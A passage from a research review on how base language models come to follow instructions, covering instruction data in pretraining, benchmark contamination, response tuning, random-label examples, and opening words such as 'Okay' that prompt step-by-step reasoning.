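Qwen2.5 was released before the 2025 exams took place, so it can't have trained on their questions. Yet on AIME 2025 it still scored about three to five times as high with the bare question as with the templates, compared with about three times as high on AIME 2024. Memory of particular questions therefore can't fully explain the advantage. This is only a partial check, though, because the absolute scores are low and new competition problems often resemble old ones.

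Format can also determine whether leaked questions help. The Olmo 3 developers found all of GSM8K in their candidate training data, but leaving it in did not raise the model's GSM8K score. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies didn't match the test's format.

### What developers now put into base models

Qwen's training data are not public, but Olmo 3's are, and they contain a large amount of the kind of data the hypothesis describes. After pretraining Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens, its developers mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens, of which 13.9% were synthetic question-answer data, 6.1% were instruction data, and about 8% were reasoning traces.

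The instruction data came from two collections, FLAN and Tülu 3. OLMo 2 also used FLAN, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 57.3 million FLAN documents in the pool for OLMo 2's mid-training. Tülu 3 is a set of requests and responses that the institute had built for instruction tuning. For Olmo 3, the developers removed the chat markers from Tülu 3 and joined the messages with blank lines, so the base model trained on nearly the same format that Liu and colleagues suspect was in Qwen's training data.

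The instruction data made up only about 0.1% of the tokens in these two stages, but it came near the end of training and included 1.45 million Tülu 3 documents. That is roughly 1,400 times the number of instruction-response pairs Hewitt and colleagues needed to instruction-tune a model.

The developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training, and they found that this helped the base model too. In a trial run without either, the average score on their base-model tests fell from 50.7 to 48.8, with the largest drop in math. Because they removed both together, the trial doesn't show how much the instruction data contributed.

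Even the ordinary web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining lean toward this style. The developers trained a classifier to recognize high-quality text and used it to decide which pages to keep or repeat. Their examples of high-quality text included chatbot conversations and answers to people's questions. Pages that read like good answers were therefore more likely to be selected, even though the people who wrote them had probably never seen a chatbot.

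Other developers use similar data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists question-answer pairs and instruction data as typical ingredients of mid-training, alongside high-quality general text. It cites evidence that instruction data making up about 1% of the training samples can greatly reduce the instruction tuning a model needs later.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) traces the practice of including instruction data in pretraining to about late 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention it. It lists Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo as models whose pretraining explicitly included such data. Llama 3's developers chose their data mix partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks, which can favor text that resembles the tests even if nobody deliberately adds instruction data.

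So developers may have released a "never instruction-tuned" model before a separate instruction-tuning stage, but its training data often already includes instruction examples.

### How much the newer data raised scores

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task", as distinct from training on the test questions themselves. To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They modeled a model's accuracy $A$ as

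$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, $r$ is the chance score and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, mainly because the older models improved much more than the newer ones.

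In a further check, they fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The gaps were 8.6 and 22.3 points, close to the original difference between old and new models. This shows that training on similar data would be enough to explain the newer models' lead, though it doesn't prove that they had trained on such data.

Question format also made a large difference here. On ARC and HellaSwag, two tests with four possible answers per question, the newer models had no significant lead when researchers scored the text of each answer separately. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models did much better than the older ones. The questions and answers were the same, so the newer models probably led because they were better at lettered multiple choice, not because they had memorized test items.

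Missing instructions can't explain the newer models' whole lead, because the MMLU and GSM8K prompts already contained five demonstrations. According to the Bayesian account, five examples should usually make the task clear. Either five examples were not enough for the older models, or training on such tasks also made the newer models better at doing them. Instruction data in pretraining may therefore help a model do tasks better as well as recognize requests.

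### Base models without instruction data

To find out what ordinary text teaches a model about instructions, researchers would need a base model trained without instruction collections, synthetic question-answer pairs or chatbot conversations copied onto the web. They also couldn't select pages for resembling such material. Training only on documents that predate chatbots would meet most of these conditions. The training data would still include exam papers, quiz books and advice columns, but these are ordinary text, so what a model learns from them is part of what researchers would be trying to find out.

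GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 come close to having no instruction data in their training, because their developers trained them before large instruction collections such as FLAN existed. A hint or a task description helped them somewhat, but GPT-2 failed at almost all of Efrat and Levy's explicit instructions. Both models are also much weaker overall than current ones, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the later improvement came from instruction data.

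DeepSeek-V3-Base is far stronger, but using it to show that clean models seldom answer bare questions would be circular. Liu and colleagues inferred that it was clean from how seldom it answers such questions, not from a record of its data.

### The bare question as a test of training history

Testing a model with bare questions can still give some evidence about its training data. If the model answers every bare question and does worse with several templates, its training data probably included many similar questions followed directly by answers. The evidence is stronger if the questions are newer than the model, and if models with known training data behave as expected on the same test. The obvious comparison is between versions of Olmo 3 from before and after mid-training.

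A drop in accuracy with one chat template is much weaker evidence, since Westerhoff and colleagues found such drops in a Llama model too. A low score on bare questions also doesn't show that a model's training data contained no instruction data. OLMo-2-7B's mid-training included instruction data, yet its base version scored only 17% on Davidson and colleagues' bare questions, against 82% with instructions, because the task wasn't clear from the questions alone.

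A competition problem usually contains its own instruction, such as "Find the least positive integer". Removing the template leaves that instruction in place and deletes only the chat markers and some general advice about reasoning and boxing the answer. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 does better on math without these additions, but they didn't test it with no instruction at all, so their results don't show that instructions are useless.

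Even for Qwen, the bare prompt isn't always best. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) measured how reliably the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B replied in the right language. A question-answer template lowered the score from 65.27% to 59.26% when the reply had to be in the same language as the prompt, but raised it from 29.41% to 44.68% when the reply had to be in a different language.

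## Do models learn to respond to instructions during pretraining?

Another way to study instructions is to delete them from the training data instead of the prompt. In response tuning, a base model trains on good responses alone, such as a tiramisu recipe without the request for one. At test time, it gets requests as usual. This tuning never pairs requests with responses, so if the model answers a request for tiramisu with a tiramisu recipe, it must have learned that link in pretraining.

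Hewitt and colleagues tested this in September 2024. Response tuning has the same objective as instruction tuning, except that an empty string replaces every instruction. It minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\text{response}_i\mid \text{empty string}).$$

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the 1,030 responses alone from LIMA, a small set of carefully selected instruction-response pairs. They also trained a second copy of each model on the full pairs. Both copies then answered the same new requests, and a language model picked the better response each time, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the model trained only on responses was as good as the copy trained on full pairs.

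The response-tuned Llama model won 43.3% of the time and the response-tuned OLMo model won 43.7%. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

The models could still have received some information about the instructions. Almost 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which might teach a model how requests and answers go together. When GPT-4 rewrote those openings, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time. The chat template's tags also named a user and an assistant. With the meaningless tags "A" and "B" instead, response-tuned Llama won 41.8% of the time.

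A base model could know the link and still lose so badly if it seldom tries to answer. Let $u$ be the request, $y$ a good response, and $a$ the event that the model answers the request instead of continuing it in some other way. If good responses hardly ever turn up in those other continuations, then

$$p(y\mid u)\approx p(a\mid u)\;p(y\mid u,a).$$

Response tuning can raise $p(a\mid u)$, the chance that the model answers at all, but it doesn't directly teach the model which answer fits which request, $p(y\mid u,a)$. The model may need little training to do that. On Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test, instruction tuning improved neither Llama's score nor OLMo's (74.5% before, 74.3% after).

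### Why OLMo's training data matter

If a base model had already trained on requests paired with responses, response tuning might only bring back what it learned from those pairs, and the experiment would show little about what models learn from ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, so they added OLMo-7B, whose developers had stated publicly that they did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data in its pretraining. That statement applies to the February 2024 version, not to the later OLMo models that trained on instruction collections.

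OLMo's win rate was almost the same as Llama's, so the effect probably doesn't require deliberately including instruction data in pretraining. But ordinary web pages contain questions followed by answers, and some of LIMA's examples come from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The OLMo result therefore suggests that a model can learn the link between instructions and responses from ordinary pages, but not that it could do so if those pages contained no questions followed by answers.

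### Human ratings of response-tuned models

A parallel study, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), tested four newer base models. It used the responses from three datasets: Alpaca (52,000 responses written by GPT-4), Dolly (15,000 written by people) and LIMA. Three undergraduates rated the models' answers to 805 requests. The table shows the percentage they judged "not acceptable". "Pairs" means ordinary instruction tuning.

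| Base model | No tuning | Alpaca: pairs | Alpaca: responses only | Dolly: pairs | Dolly: responses only | LIMA: pairs | LIMA: responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 18 | 14 | 17 |

Leaving out the instructions made the answers worse in all 12 comparisons, but even the worst response-tuned model gave acceptable answers 82% of the time. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.00 out of 5 when tuned on Alpaca responses alone, compared with 4.22 when tuned on the instructions as well and 2.12 with no tuning.

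The pretraining data for these four models are not public. An and colleagues argue that text in their chat format can't have been common in the data, because the untuned models rarely gave valid responses. This doesn't rule out question-answer pairs in some other format, such as the joined pairs that may explain Qwen's results. Their additional test on OLMo-7B is more informative. The response-tuned version won 37% of the time against its counterpart, somewhat less than in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment.

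### What a 43% win rate means

A 43% win rate is still below parity, and the opponent was only a small model tuned on 1,030 examples. The judge had to prefer one response even if both models followed the request or neither did, so the win rate doesn't mean that the model followed 43% of the requests.

Style also affects win rates. An and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the training responses to be clearer, better organized and friendlier. Models trained on the rewritten responses beat models trained on the originals in 22 of 24 comparisons, with win rates as high as 70%. The rewriting may have improved the content too, but the larger model's instructions were mostly about presentation. A response-tuned model learns the same style as its instruction-tuned counterpart, while an untuned base model doesn't, so some of the rise in win rate from 2.4% to 43.3% probably reflects style.

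Style can't explain most of it, however. An and colleagues also used InFoBench, a test that splits each request into separate requirements and counts how many the response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them without tuning, 69% after response tuning on Alpaca and 77% after ordinary tuning. Response tuning gave about 80% of the improvement that ordinary tuning did for this model, and between 83% and 90% for the other three.

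Response-tuned models seem to fall short partly because they miss details in the instructions. For example, one request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned version got both details right.

### Can a model learn when to refuse?

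Refusals are a harder test because the model has to match them to the right requests. An and colleagues added as many as 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without any requests. A model that had learned only to produce responses like these might refuse at random.

An and colleagues' conclusion that response-tuned models approach their instruction-tuned twins on refusals is true of some models and far from true of others. With 500 refusals added to Alpaca responses, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of unsafe requests, up from 42% without them and close to its twin's 92%. Llama-3.1-8B with LIMA responses refused 85%, more than its twin's 77%. But Mistral-7B with Dolly responses refused only 39%, against 87% for its twin. For Gemma-2-2B with LIMA responses, adding the 500 refusals raised the rate only from 24% to 25%, while the twin reached 69%.

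Even so, the refusals weren't random. One of the test sets contains harmless requests worded like unsafe ones. The Mistral model that rarely refused overall still refused 57% of the unsafe requests in this set and only 7% of the harmless ones. The training refusals often mention what they are refusing, such as harm to animals, which gives the model a topic to match. But matching individual words would not be enough to separate these requests, so the model must have used more of their meaning.

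### Training on poems, math and chess

Response tuning still teaches a model what a broad range of good answers looks like. To test whether even that was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained the base models on one narrow task at a time, which they call single-task finetuning. The table shows the resulting models' win rates on general requests against the same base models tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
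|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 grade-school math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the poetry-tuned Llama model, but its table of results gives that figure for math and 22.9% for poetry.)

Llama-2-7B, finetuned only on poems, could still explain in prose how US states got their names. The model finetuned on math problems also gave ordinary answers to most requests, but it often ended them with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. It used the full style of those solutions mainly for requests that resembled its math problems.

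Chess was the exception. Almost every output of the chess-tuned models was a chess game, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always start with one of a few moves, so the models learned to start that way too.

Single-task tuning is weaker evidence about pretraining than response tuning is, because its training data contain instruction-response pairs. A model trained on hundreds of cases of "Write a poem called X" followed by a poem might learn the general rule that a request is followed by text that fulfills it. An and colleagues avoided this problem by training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts that weren't answers to anything. GPT-4o had rewritten the excerpts in a friendly, conversational tone. GPT-4's average rating of the model's responses still rose from 2.12 to 3.24, though the assistant-like tone may well have helped.

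A model tuned for one job may still answer many other kinds of requests, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing it for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

### Three rules and no training

Hewitt and colleagues then changed Llama-2-7B's behavior with no training at all. They gave each token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$, based on the text so far, $x$, and used it to adjust the base model's probabilities:

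$$p_{\text{new}}(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v}p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x)\,e^{r(v,x)}}.$$

A score of 0 leaves a token's relative probability unchanged, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. Three rules set the scores:

- **End sooner.** The score of the end-of-text token is 15 × (response length)/250. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to other tokens.
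- **Change 15 tokens.** Eight tokens become less likely everywhere, including "I", "We", "should" and the symbols that make up the chat tags. Seven become slightly more likely, including the exclamation point, the line break and marks for lists and headings.
- **Repeat less.** Every token already in the response gets a score of −1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely. In the published code, this also applies to the tokens of the request.

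With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned version, about as often as it did after training on math or poetry. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

The rules make the same adjustments whether the request is for a tiramisu recipe or an explanation of kickball, so the base model must supply the content of the answer. The rules make some common failures less likely. Hewitt and colleagues lowered the probability of "I", "We" and "should" because base models used these words when they refused for no good reason, and of the tag symbols because the models kept repeating the template. The untuned model's 2.4% therefore partly reflects trouble with the chat format and with stopping.

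Hewitt and colleagues knew what they wanted from the rules and adjusted them by hand on 56 practice requests before running the final test. The answers were also mediocre. The researchers consider only one of the three examples they print, the one about kickball, really good, though they add that many other answers were more reasonable.

### Why did FLAN need instructions?

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022) tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on about 60 datasets, with an instruction for every example, and called the tuned model FLAN. For comparison, they tuned other versions without instructions. One trained on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." Another also had a label naming the task and dataset before each input.

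They then tested all the versions on four kinds of task that were not in the tuning data. Both versions tuned without instructions did substantially worse than FLAN, and Wei and colleagues concluded that training with instructions is crucial for new tasks.

Part of the conflict arises because the two papers focus on different comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues emphasize how far response-tuned models rose above the base model, while Wei and colleagues emphasize how far their models fell below FLAN. A model can improve on the base model and still do worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart, as the response-tuned models did.

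The training also differed, which probably matters more. Response tuning removes the whole request, so the model gets no practice in connecting inputs to outputs. FLAN's version without instructions kept the inputs and removed only the words that named the task. Given "The dog runs.", the model had to learn to guess from the sentence alone that a French translation should follow. Practice in identifying tasks without instructions might make a model worse at using an instruction when one appears. FLAN also provided much more training. Its tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, while LIMA has only about a thousand responses.

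The tests differ too. For a chat request like "How did US states get their names?", the topic largely determines what a good response is. In natural language inference, one of FLAN's test tasks, the model is given two sentences that could also be paraphrased or translated, so the correct response depends on the instruction. Pretraining may be enough to teach a model which answers suit a familiar kind of question, while a less familiar task may require practice with instructions.

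The version trained with dataset labels is the best evidence that tuning on instructions teaches something new. Its labels identified the task during training, yet it still did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks, whether the test prompts used labels or full instructions. Practice with instructions in ordinary sentences seems to have helped FLAN handle new instructions. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning with instructions lowered scores on new tasks.

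To find out which difference matters most, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same examples, removing the instruction from the examples for one copy and the whole input for the other. They could then give both copies the chat test and the new tasks.

### Was the ability hidden or new?

These experiments could mean that base models can already respond to instructions and tuning only makes the ability visible, or that even slight training creates the ability. In the formula above, tuning should mostly raise $p(a\mid u)$, the chance of answering, if the ability already exists, but should also substantially improve $p(y\mid u,a)$, the choice of answer, if training creates it.

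Response tuning and the three rules both favor the hidden-ability explanation, because neither supplies the link between requests and answers. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) adds some support. It measured how well OLMo 2 models keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores by up to 52.4 points when they had to answer open-ended questions. It didn't raise their scores on an implicit measure that didn't depend on answering questions, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. These base models had already trained on some instruction data, so the result shows only that later tuning didn't improve the tracking ability.

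*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning leaves the average probability of correct responses almost unchanged. The model's behavior still changes a lot, which is possible because an average over many tokens can hide a large change in a few. Suppose tuning raises the probability of the first token of a 200-token response from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. The average log-probability per token rises by only $\ln(90)/200\approx0.02$, but the model becomes 90 times as likely to start that response.

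However, instruction tuning does more than adjust the style of a model's output. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that tuning changes how models process repeated information, and cites earlier work that found changes in their attention heads and internal representations. Davidson and colleagues found that tuned models produce better function vectors from instructions. But these changes don't show that models were unable to connect requests with answers before tuning.

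For everyday questions, models very likely learn during pretraining which answers fit which requests. A small amount of training, or even a few rules, makes them much more likely to give those answers. The InFoBench scores suggest that training on instruction-response pairs then makes models follow the details of a request more closely. Response tuning provides much less evidence about unusual instructions, such as Efrat and Levy's request for the *n*th word of a sentence, because chat tests consist mostly of the kinds of questions people already ask and answer online.

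## Can examples or opening words do the work of an instruction?

Text other than an instruction, even examples with wrong answers, can also steer a base model toward the right task. In a January 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave base models two examples with randomly chosen labels. On three datasets, these two examples produced 53% to 93% of the improvement that many correctly labeled examples did.

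### Examples with random labels

The models labeled each item True or False. The items were proposed solutions to math problems on GSM8K, answers to questions that people often get wrong on TruthfulQA, and claims that one chatbot response was better than another on Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B judged the math solutions and Llama-3.1-70B judged the rest. In each prompt, half the examples were labeled True and half False, regardless of their content.

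On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within a point of correctly labeled examples. On TruthfulQA, four random examples beat no examples by about 13 points. On GSM8K, four random examples raised the score from about 51% to 61%. Guessing would score 50%, because the test pairs one right solution with one wrong one. Sixteen correctly labeled examples reached about 68%, so the four random ones gave roughly 10 of the 17 points that the correctly labeled ones added.

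*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that correct labels matter surprisingly little in classification examples. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that even random examples clarify the concept behind the task, the format and the words to answer with.

The Bayesian account gives a similar explanation. The evidence from one demonstration, for the right task $t^*$ against a rival $t$, splits into two terms:

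$$\log\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)}=\log\frac{p(x_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n\mid t)}+\log\frac{p(y_n\mid x_n,t^*)}{p(y_n\mid x_n,t)}.$$

The first term depends only on the input, so a random label doesn't change it. The second term depends on the label, but even a wrong label is evidence against any task in which "True" and "False" rarely appear.

Suppose that in texts that judge claims, the right label has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while in ordinary running text each has a probability of 0.001. One right and one wrong label then favor the judging task over running text by 90,000 to 1 (0.09 to 0.000001). But the labels might also be coin flips, with a probability of 0.5 each. The same two labels favor coin flips over judging by nearly 3 to 1 (0.25 to 0.09), and eight labels, half of them right, do so by about 60 to 1. A few random labels should therefore help a lot,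 and many should start to hurt. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels did stop improving at about four examples.

This may also explain the one dataset where random labels didn't help. The task was to judge whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Llama-3.1-70B already scored about 75% without examples, close to the 78% it reached with many correctly labeled examples, and examples with random labels significantly lowered its score. The model had apparently identified the task from the prompt alone, so the examples added little except misleading labels.

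Evidence from inside models is similar. Cho and colleagues found that demonstrations lead a model to discard information irrelevant to the task, and that mismatched labels weaken this effect but don't eliminate it. The balance of labels matters too. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave base models eight examples that all had the same label, the opposite of the right answer, and reported that the labels could then override the meaning of the test item.

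Random labels work here partly because "True" and "False" already have suitable meanings. If the labels were "A" and "B", randomly labeled examples could not show which one stood for a true claim.

The models could also supply most of the missing information themselves. Shrivastava and colleagues used a model's predictions from one round as the labels for the next, after correcting predictions that contradicted each other. This produced 83% to 100% of the improvement from correct labels, although on TruthfulQA the correction step leaked some of the true answers. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 correct labels instead of 2,000, however, raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the methods without correct labels mostly gained nothing. The researchers conclude that larger training runs probably teach the model something new.

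### The same eight examples before every request

Examples can help even when they come from a different task. Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, put the same eight examples before every request. Each example had an instruction, an input and an output. One instruction was to say whether the speaker in a dialogue was an "agent" or a "customer". The request that followed had its own instruction.

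On 119 tasks that did not appear in the examples, this prefix on average improved base models' scores by 34.58% and tuned models' scores by 12.26%, both in relative terms. The base models were from the GPT-3, OPT, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX families, which are all old now.

Ye and colleagues replaced one part of the prefix at a time with random words or sentences to find out which parts mattered. They did this on 12 tasks with the largest GPT-3 base model.

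| Prefix | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7 |
| Eight intact examples | 44.2 |
| Random inputs | 44.3 |
| Random outputs | 38.3 |
| Random instructions | 31.2 |
| Random instructions, plus a sentence listing the possible answers | 38.9 |

The inputs made no difference, but without real instructions the prefix was almost useless. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the examples that each output repeats a word from its instruction, and then relies more on the instruction in the actual request. This hypothesis would explain why one-word classification examples also helped on tasks that call for longer text.

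The prefix can make the model more likely to answer, as response tuning does, but without any training. The request still needs its own instruction to identify the task, because the prefix contains nothing about it. The model scored 56.7 with four examples of the actual task, much better than with the prefix alone, and 60.2 with both. The prefix made two families of tuned models, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, perform worse.

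### Supplying the first two tokens of the response

The last few characters before the answer can also change what a base model writes. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that an earlier team's prompts ended with a stray space. A Llama model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if a space follows "is", it continues with a distance in kilometers. This happens because Llama's word tokens usually include the space before the word, and a separate space mostly comes before a number. Removing the space improved accuracy, especially with random examples.

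Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, wrote the start of the response themselves and let the model continue. When they started the base model Olmo-3-7B's responses with two tokens (a period followed by a blank line, then the word "Okay"), its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For the base model Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

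Here are the results for all seven tests, in percent, averaged over 32 responses per problem. HumanEval tests programming and the others test math.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no opening | With opening | After reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B, no opening | With opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
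| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On Qwen3-14B, the opening did about as well as reinforcement learning on every math test, but it lowered the programming score. On Olmo-3-7B, it did better than reinforcement learning on the two easiest math tests and clearly worse on the four harder ones. So the headline comparison of 78% with 75% doesn't hold for difficult problems.

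The prompt ended with a reminder about where to put the answer, and that sentence had no period. Without help, Olmo usually began by adding the period, as if it were completing a document. If it then left a blank line, it nearly always wrote "Okay" and worked through the problem, and 72% of these responses were correct. If it started a new line without leaving a blank one, it often wrote "Answer" or "Problem", and only 25% were correct.

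Either token is enough on its own. The period and blank line scored 76.6%, and "Okay" scored 74.9%. The choice of text matters, though, since none of ten random openings scored above 47.1%.

Longer responses explain only part of the gain. The opening increased the average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, and *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that "Okay" and "Alright" also lead to longer reasoning in models already trained to reason. But some other openings made Olmo's responses twice as long again and scored lower than no opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" still did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

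### Choosing an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues found these openings by a search that never looked at the correct answers. First they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to produce by itself, averaged over 100 practice problems. Then they had the model write 16 responses to each of 30 problems after each opening and recorded the final answers. For opening $c$ and problem $x$, let $\hat p_c(a\mid x)$ be the fraction of responses that gave answer $a$. The disagreement among the answers is their entropy,

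$$H=-\sum_a \hat p_c(a\mid x)\log_2 \hat p_c(a\mid x),$$

and the search picks the opening with the lowest average entropy. If all 16 responses agree, the entropy is 0. If 12 give one answer and 4 give another, it is 0.81, and if all 16 differ, it is 4. Olmo's winning opening averaged 0.44, compared with 1.46 for no opening.

This works when wrong answers vary more than right ones, which is common in math. In a check of 500 openings, the chosen one scored within 1.1 points of the best, which suggests that it worked well here.

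However, responses can also agree without being correct. The opening "Problem" had an entropy of 0.80, lower than with no opening, but only 6.3% of its answers were correct. The search also counts "no answer" as an answer, and on Llama-3.1-8B the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token.

The search's openings scored higher than those from an automatic method that did use correct answers. The automatic method began Olmo's response with "Let's analyze the problem carefully." and scored 67.0% on MATH-500, against 77.9% for the search's two-token opening. For Qwen3-14B, it wrote a 64-token plan that scored 79.3%, against 86.6% for the search's opening. Wang and colleagues ran the automatic method only once per model, so a better sentence may exist.

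### "No opening" is not "no instruction"

All the prompts in the main comparison contained instructions. Olmo's instruction was to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on the last line, and Qwen's was to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The 42% and 72% are therefore scores with an instruction, not null-instruction baselines, and the openings improved on them.

Telling Olmo to work step by step was evidently not enough to make it do so reliably, but it did work step by step when given the opening words.

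One of the other prompts has four worked examples and no instruction. With this prompt, an opening raised Olmo-3-7B from 38.8% to 67.5% and Qwen3-14B from 52.3% to 83.0%, so an opening can help a lot without an instruction. On SmolLM3-3B, another base model, it made almost no difference (38.0% and 38.2%). Wang and colleagues did not test a bare question with and without an opening. That test would show more directly whether "Okay" can replace the whole instruction.

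On some tasks, an opening word clearly couldn't replace an instruction. "Okay" affects how the model responds, but after "Q: Egypt" it would not indicate that the task is to name a capital. An opening also can't supply facts the model lacks. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a generic opening did not help models with open-ended factual questions.

### What reinforcement learning changed

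Supplying an opening $c$ bypasses $p(c\mid x)$, the probability that the model starts that way, without changing $p(y\mid x,c)$, the probability that it then continues with $y$. Reinforcement learning could change either probability. It raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, the models before and after training made similar predictions when given the same text.

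Wang and colleagues then had one model start each response and the other finish it. The table shows Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, in percent.

| Model that starts | Base model finishes | Reinforcement-learned model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement-learned model | 77.7 | 75.1 |

The start of the response accounts for almost the whole difference. On this test, the base model could already solve the problems about as well as the trained one, but it seldom started in a way that led to a solution. Even without being given an opening, it solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 tries.

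The opening word has to come early to work. In a similar test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71%, but inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% without it.

### Turning "chicken" into a signal to reason

"Okay" probably works because of what follows it in the training data. It is the first word of about 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the data and repeating part of the mid-training. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another they also replaced the label "Question:" in a set of short question-answer documents with "Okay,". The rest of the training stayed the same. These are the scores on MATH-500, in percent.

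| Opening (after a period and blank line) | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening at all | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Before the edit, a response that began with "Chicken" tended to turn into a new problem about chicken nuggets. After it, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts. The scores are low because these models had only a tenth of the usual mid-training. With the same edit applied to all 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the edit.

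This is much stronger evidence than the 83% figure alone, because the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. Scores without an opening also rose after the edits, but by far less than the score for "Chicken". The experiment doesn't establish why they rose. A similar edit worked on SmolLM3-3B.

Two results show that an opening word can work without being common in the reasoning traces. "Okay" kept working after the edit removed it from mid-training, probably because it already helped before that stage. It failed only when the researchers used it as a label for questions instead. "Hmm" worked about as well as "Okay", although it opened only 13 of 148,607 traces. The model must have connected "Hmm" with thinking from other text, or from its similarity to words like "Okay".

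### "Think duck duck goose"

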